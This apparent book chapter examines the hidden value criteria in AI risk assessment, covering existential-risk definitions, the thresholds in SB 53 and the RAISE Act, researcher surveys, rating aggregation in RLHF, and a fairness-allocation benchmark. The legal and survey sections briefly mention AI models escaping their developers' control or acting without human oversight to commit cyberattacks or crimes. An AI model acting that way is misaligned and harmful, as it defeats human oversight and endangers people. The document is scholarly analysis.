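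Arguments that some list of rights is natural face familiar objections. John Locke derived rights to life, liberty and property from a law of nature that he believed God had made. Jeremy Bentham dismissed natural rights as "nonsense upon stilts". A modern defender might appeal instead to facts about human beings, such as that they feel pain and make plans for their lives. But because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", the fact that people make plans doesn't by itself show that nobody may interfere with them.

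Agreement supports rights better than it supports any welfare formula. In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, and no comparable vote has endorsed the sum, the minimum or the Nash product. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in discussions about the foundations of such a declaration, reported that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

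That agreement is strong evidence that a ban on torture or slavery would be widely acceptable as a limit on AI systems. It is much weaker evidence about new cases, such as minds that can copy themselves, because the governments that voted in 1948 were not considering them. It also leaves unresolved the old conflict between the right to own property and the right to an adequate standard of living. The declaration includes both, and leaves each state to decide how heavily to tax the owners of AI systems to provide that standard for people who have lost their jobs to those systems.

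## How an assessor's criterion stays hidden, and how to bring it into view

Assessors of AI often don't list the criteria they use. A criterion may lie in a definition, a legal threshold, a survey scale, a training method or a benchmark score, and the assessor may not have noticed choosing it. This makes it harder for readers to dispute than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they can read the list of rights and say which one they would add or remove.

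### Existential risk and humanity's potential

Research on the worst outcomes of AI relies heavily on the idea of an *existential risk*. In 2013 Bostrom defined this as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened it to one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is a matter of fact, but nobody can tell whether a surviving civilisation has lost its potential without first deciding which futures are worth having.

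Bostrom made that decision openly. By his definition, a civilisation suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. The table applies his definition and two simpler ones to four imaginary futures.

| Future | Is technological maturity lost? | Do humans go extinct? | Do at least 10% of people die in a disaster? |
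|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pandemic kills half of humanity, and the survivors rebuild | No | No | Yes |
| People live in peace and fairness for a billion years with no major new technology | Yes | No | No |
| People stop having children by choice, and digital minds settle the galaxy | No | Yes | No |

The definitions agree only about the asteroid. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's definition puts a sustainable and fair society that lasts a billion years in the same category as nuclear extinction. They trace this to the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the total view, a duty to put the far future first, and transhumanism, the view that exploring forms of life beyond the human one is valuable. They expect that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers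 accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They concede that an unpopular view can still be true, but they think it risky for a field that speaks for all of humanity to rely on this approach alone.

Cremer and Kemp argue that Ord's definition doesn't avoid the problem, even though it leaves "potential" open. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level and only then hold a "Long Reflection" about what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order can't work, because people can't tell whether the risk is low until they know what would count as losing their potential. They add that the neutral wording hides values, since Ord's book dwells on settling space and treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe. In this respect they prefer Bostrom's definition, because readers can see its assumptions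 and reject them.

They grant their opponents one good reply. Almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove many futures that somebody values, so people can agree to prevent both without agreeing on an ideal. The reply is much weaker for AI policy, because someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in overcoming its biological limits will see an AI slowdown as an existential risk, while someone who fears losing control of AI will see acceleration as one.

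Defenders of the field also argue that people with many different worldviews reach similar conclusions, provided they believe that the future could contain far more value than the present and that people have a duty to protect it. But these two premises exclude most person-affecting views, as well as Torres's position that the only bad thing about extinction is the way people die. The agreement is therefore among people who already accept an impersonal view.

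The definition also affects how people understand forecasts. Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. A reader who cares only about extinction cannot tell how much of that estimate should worry her. The chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, from the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition excludes genocide, because genocide destroys one people and leaves the rest of humanity alive. A funder who ranks projects by existential risk alone will therefore treat genocide as a minor evil, even though Bostrom's definition does not commit him to that view.

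Cremer and Kemp suggest studying how likely extinction and other catastrophes are separately from why they would be bad and which societies are worth having. This is an improvement because people who disagree about the value of future generations can still work together on the probability that an AI system kills everyone. But a research centre that estimates the chance of extinction, and not the chance of permanent servitude, has still made a value judgement about which one deserves its money. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always depend partly on values.

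### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have to be more exact than philosophers, because a company must be able to tell whether a law applies to it. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to either of two results in a single incident:

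- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit such risks.

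New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the legislature amended it to match California's law more closely. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats the Californian definition almost word for word, and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as lost property.

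These definitions leave out many serious losses:

- *Harm in small amounts.* If a model's cyberattacks on hospitals killed 40 people in each of 100 separate incidents, 4,000 people would die and no incident would reach the threshold, unless the damage to property did.
- *Harm by other routes.* Mass unemployment, discrimination and loss of privacy don't involve any of the listed acts.
- *Loss of political power.* Both laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a legal programme of AI surveillance would not count.
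- *Losses to poor people.* Destroying a data centre worth $1.2 billion passes the threshold. Destroying 10,000 homes worth $80,000 each, or $800 million in total, does not.
- *Harm to anyone who isn't a person.* Animals and digital minds do not count.

The world could therefore move into future A, where group 3 has a welfare of 3, or future D, where one group loses its political rights, without a catastrophe in the legal sense. The definition also does not distinguish disasters by size above the threshold, so an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone both qualify.

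California's SB 53 sets the threshold for "catastrophic" risk at 50 deaths. A State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as 100, so an incident that killed 75 people would have fallen outside the draft but falls inside the law. Dividing the law's $1 billion damage threshold by 50 gives $20 million per death, although nothing suggests that the legislature meant this as a price for a life. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative that defined "catastrophic" harm as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which works out at $100,000 per death. More than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of such harm from AI within five years unless people introduce more safeguards. The survey's death threshold is 20,000 times California's, so the 10% estimate doesn't apply to California's definition.

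Legislators can fairly answer that the definition only decides when certain duties apply, and that other laws deal with other harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the many state laws on bias and consumer deception, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a similar contrast for SB 53. The omissions mislead when people use the legal definition to judge how AI is going overall. From 2027 California will publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, and several consecutive reports with no incidents could look like proof that AI is going well. SB 53 also requires officials to reconsider each year which models and developers it should cover, but not what counts as a catastrophe.

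### What survey respondents mean by good

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In one question, it asks "how positive or negative" they expect the overall impact on humanity to be in the long run. Respondents divide 100% among five answers: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The last answer includes human extinction as an example, but respondents get no instructions for judging a future in which some people gain and others lose.

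Suppose three groups have welfare levels of 20, 15 and 10 today, for a total of 45 and a minimum of 10. Two researchers make the same forecast, but one judges it by total welfare and the other by the welfare of the worst-off group.

| Future | Probability | Judged by total welfare | Judged by the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Good | Bad |
| C | 30% | Good | Good |
| Extinction | 20% | Bad | Bad |
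| **Total probability of a good outcome** | | **80%** | **30%** |

The survey would record an optimist and a pessimist, and their average of 55% would match neither answer. Conversely, two people who expect different futures may give the same numbers.

In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The spread in these answers certainly reflects doubt about what will happen, but some of it may also come from different standards for what counts as good or bad, and we can't tell how much from the question.

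A narrower question reduces the problem. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and the group published in September 2026. Asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. With three versions of the question combined, 51% gave at least 10%.

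People can answer the part about extinction without deciding how to weigh gains against losses. The part about power is harder because, if AI systems governed wisely and everybody lived well, some respondents would call it a severe loss of power and others would call it a success. Wording can matter greatly even for a question of fact. The same researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every *task* better than people, but 2098 as the matching date for automating every *occupation*. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the survey replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

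Newer polls still use the general question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be very or fairly good and 29.1% expected it to be bad. A pollster could separate forecasts from values by describing several futures and asking separately how likely each one is and how good it would be.

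### The voting rule inside human ratings

Developers of language models collect judgements on a much larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people say which of two answers they prefer, and the developer pools their choices to train the model. Raters disagree, so the method must settle disagreements somehow, even if nobody has chosen a rule.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on pooled ratings has the same average effect on people's welfare as a lottery. The lottery draws one rater at random for each request and follows that rater's choice. Theorists call this rule a *random dictatorship* if each rater has the same chance of selection for every request and always picks the answer he or she prefers.

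An example shows how this rule differs from others. Suppose 70 people slightly prefer answer X to answer Y, and each gains 1 unit of welfare from getting X instead. The other 30 strongly prefer Y, and each gains 5 units from getting it instead of X. As in the paper, the table measures welfare relative to a model that chooses by coin flip. If X appears 70% of the time, each person in the majority gains 1 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.2 units.

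| Rule | How often the model gives X | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings | 70% | +0.2 | −1.0 | −16 |
| Highest total welfare | 0% | −0.5 | +2.5 | +40 |
| Nobody does worse than with a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooled ratings give the lowest total of the three because raters report only which answer they prefer, not how much it matters to them. The choice of raters also determines how much weight each group gets. If a company recruits 90% of its raters from the majority, perhaps because of the languages they speak, the model gives X 90% of the time and each member of the minority loses 2 units instead of 1. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding that the minority should count for less.

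An advantage of the lottery is that no rater can get a better result by lying. If a developer instead maximised total welfare based on how strongly people said they preferred each outcome, people would have a reason to exaggerate. Critics of pooled ratings should therefore compare them with rules that people can manipulate, not with an ideal sum of everyone's true welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied several rules to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. For the chatbot answers, they used the preferences of 2,387 raters. Pooling the ratings left some raters worse off than a random model would have, but so did maximising total welfare. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Replacing the sum with a random dictatorship caused a limited loss in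 all four datasets, so the result in the 70–30 example is possible but not typical.

The proof assumes that a fixed set of features captures what people care about, and that users make the same kinds of requests that raters saw in training. Companies also train their models in other ways, so the equivalence is only approximate for a real chatbot. The conclusion that the makeup of the rater pool determines each group's weight depends less on these conditions, because any method that pools choices without recording who made them gives more influence to groups that supply more of the ratings.

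### A benchmark for fairness and its own formula

Researchers can study a finished model by giving it something to share out. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. Each of the 63 test cases contained 50 maths or general-knowledge tasks. A failed task could go to another recipient, so a case could last about 100 rounds. The researchers treated each task as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counted as having more welfare. Giving tasks to the ablest recipients produced more correct answers for the money spent, while spreading them more evenly reduced inequality.

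They scored the results as

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

where the Gini index measures how unequally the allocator shared out the tasks, and the return is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. They also tested simple rules, such as always picking the recipient with the fewest tasks so far. The table gives a selection.

| Allocator | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Efficiency (return) | Score |
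|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored highest of the 20 models, but two simple rules beat it, and random choice beat 15 of the models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, because they accept severe inequality for the sake of productivity.

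The results support the finding that the models allocate tasks unequally better than they support the label "utilitarian". In this benchmark, a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it receives. A utilitarian would add up those numbers, and the sum is the same however the allocator divides a given number of tasks. Return on investment measures output, not welfare, and the models weren't good at maximising output either. None achieved much more than half the return of the simple efficiency rule. Shi and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The allocators received a rating of each recipient at the start, and several of the strongest chat models trusted it over the recipients' later results. Any inequality that comes from relying on a poor rating reflects a mistake rather than a moral principle.

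The models' behaviour also changed easily. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. They also edited the instructions of ten models to promise rewards for equal sharing or threaten penalties for inequality. Rewards and threats each raised average fairness by 0.08, but the average return fell by 7.3 points with rewards and 6.3 with threats. Appeals to evidence raised fairness by only 0.03, and appeals to the value of fairness by only 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to threats, which raised its fairness by 0.23 and lowered its return by 17.9 points.

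The exact figures may be unreliable, since the paper gives two starting values for one model's fairness, 0.385 and 0.446. Newer models have also replaced the ones it tested. But the size of the changes shows that whoever writes a system's instructions can alter how it divides things between people. When an AI system handles an application, the applicant usually can't see those instructions, so she can't tell whether the company asked for equal treatment or the highest return.

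### Why nobody notices

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal described this problem in his own field. In *The Political Element in the Development of Economic Theory* (1930), he argued that economists who claimed only to describe the economy had built political recommendations into basic ideas such as utility and equilibrium. At the time, he hoped that removing economists' values would leave a purely factual science. He later concluded that researchers need values even to decide which questions to ask, and that they should state those values openly as premises.

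Professional convention makes such premises hard to see. An economist who adds up utilities, or an official who reports the Gini index, follows a practice that teachers and reviewers already accept, so nobody asks them to defend the weights built into it. A researcher who used an unusual formula would have to explain it. The customary choice therefore gets less scrutiny than the alternatives, even when it is no better supported.

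An assessor's criterion can also stay hidden because different criteria agree in easy cases. The sum, the minimum and the Nash product agreed in 90% of Cobben and colleagues' two-player scenarios. A team that works mainly on such cases could go for years without a result that depended on which formula it used. It would have little reason to check the formula before using it on a harder case, such as a policy that makes most people much richer and a minority poorer.

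The choice is also hard to see because many words describe and evaluate at once. "Catastrophe", "harm", "bias", "safe" and "flourishing" sound like things a researcher could simply measure. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2018) calls an empirical hypothesis about causes or correlations a *mixed claim* if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "AI companions reduce users' well-being" is a mixed claim. Researchers could test it by following users for a year, but first they would have to choose what to measure as well-being. A study of pleasant feelings and a study of close friendships might produce opposite results even if neither contained a mistake.

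Alexandrova accepts mixed claims in science because people have good reason to ask about well-being, and science would be less useful if scientists refused to answer. She recommends that researchers find the value judgements in their measures, check whether people disagree about them, and consult the people the research concerns. Her advice also suits assessments of AI, where the disagreements are well known and the results may concern billions of people.

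### Stating the criterion and trying its rivals

An assessor can begin by briefly stating the four choices in her criterion: whose interests count, what to measure, how to combine the measurements, and what to rule out. For the economic model of extinction risk, Jones might write: "I count people alive now and in future generations. I measure utility from consumption and length of life, add it up, and discount the future. I rule nothing out." Bostrom's statement for his model of launch dates would begin differently, because he counts only people alive now. A reader could then see why the two models are hard to compare.

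The next step is to repeat the assessment with other criteria. This often takes little extra work, because most of the effort goes into collecting the data. An analyst can recalculate Atkinson's index for the same incomes at a different aversion to inequality. Similarly, a reader can re-rank the 20 models in the Social Welfare Function benchmark from their published averages.

| How to score the models | First | Last |
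|---|---|---|
| Published score | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | GPT-5-High |
| Average fairness × average efficiency | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5-High |
| Fairness alone | Kimi-K2-0711 | GPT-5-High |
| Efficiency alone | Hunyuan-TurboS | Grok 4 |

Each method ranks a different model first. Even multiplying the two published averages gives a different winner from the published score, presumably because Shi and colleagues scored each test case before averaging. A company that chose DeepSeek-V3 because it "allocates welfare best" would be relying on a detail of how the score was calculated.

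GPT-5-High's poor result is much more secure than the first-place result. Eighteen of the other 19 models beat it on both fairness and efficiency, so any score that rises with both averages must put it last or second to last. An assessor who reported the two results separately would give readers more information than the leaderboard, by showing that only the first-place result depends on the formula.

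A conclusion that passes such a test is robust only to the criteria included in it. An assessor who tried only the sum, the Nash product and the minimum would call future D a robust choice, although a rights criterion excludes it. The rival criteria therefore need to differ in kind, not just in the value of one parameter. For example, changing the curvature of utility in Jones's model does not test his method of adding up utilities. Similarly, new weights could not expose rights violations in Fernández Salguero's simulation, because the planner's violations were always zero.

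### Who should set the weights

Even when an assessor reports several results, somebody still has to choose between them. Cremer and Kemp want the public to have more say over which risks are worth taking, through surveys and organised deliberation. Wojtowicz and colleagues make the need for such a process clearer, because their method lets a designer set each person's weight and a minimum that nobody may fall below. They acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever sets the numbers, but they leave open who that should be.

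The food-donation data they used come from a project in which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to answer the question, working with an organisation that collects surplus food and delivers it to charities. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient charities each helped build models of their own preferences, and these models then voted on where a donation should go. This let the people affected make trade-offs, such as distance against need, that a programmer would otherwise have made for them. But someone still had to decide how much the charities' votes should count relative to the donors'.

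Sceptics point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also relies on highly educated experts who don't resemble the world's population, and few people would replace them with a randomly chosen assembly. This is a good argument for leaving estimates to experts, but a weaker one for letting them set the weights. A citizen who can't judge whether an AI system has a 1% or a 5% chance of escaping control can still say whether she would accept either risk for a longer life.

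Participation has limits under any procedure. Future people and animals cannot attend an assembly or answer a questionnaire. Digital minds might be able to, but people would first have to decide whether to include them, which is Baum's problem of standing again. A majority may also vote to ignore a minority, so a defender of rights will want some protections that participants can't vote away, and will have to defend those protections by argument.

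### Disclosure and its abuses

One objection is that disclosing a criterion doesn't make it more neutral. A company could announce that it judges its products by total consumption, publish the formula, and carry on as before. The choice of alternative criteria for comparison isn't neutral either. An assessor who compares the sum of welfare with the Nash product and the minimum includes no criterion that counts rights, and assumes that welfare is what should be measured.

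Myrdal would have agreed, since he thought that no neutral position existed. Disclosure has the more modest benefit of showing people what they disagree about. If two analysts reach opposite verdicts on a new AI system and both state their criteria, a reader can check whether they disagree about the probability of an accident or about how much weight to give the victims. Better data could settle only the first disagreement. Disclosure can't make a bad criterion acceptable, but critics need to know that someone is using it before they can argue against it.

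Reporting results under too many criteria can also bury a finding. Suppose an audit shows that a benefits system makes its poorest claimants worse off. The company that sells the system then commissions a report with 20 criteria, several of which nobody has defended, and announces that the harm appears under only 12 of them. This makes the audit's finding look like a matter of taste. Even a report written in good faith may give a busy official 20 numbers without making clear what to do.

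Psychologists face a similar problem with statistical choices. In 2016 Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed a "multiverse analysis", in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and show how the result varies. Researchers must judge which versions are reasonable, and anyone comparing moral criteria must make the same kind of judgement. Three rules would make that judgement harder to abuse. The assessor should publish the list of criteria before seeing the results. She should include only those that somebody seriously defends for the kind of decision at hand. If a criterion has an adjustable parameter, she should report the value at which the verdict changes instead of a long list of results.

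For futures A, B and C, such a report need only state that A has the largest total, that B overtakes it once aversion to inequality passes about 0.66, and that C leads only above about 3.4. An official could learn from this how strongly she had to care about the worst-off before her answer changed. She would still have to choose between the futures herself, but she could then defend her judgement in public. The audit of the benefits system needs even less. Its main finding, that the poorest claimants lost money, is true under every criterion, and the company's 20 scores matter only for deciding whether gains to other people could justify the loss.
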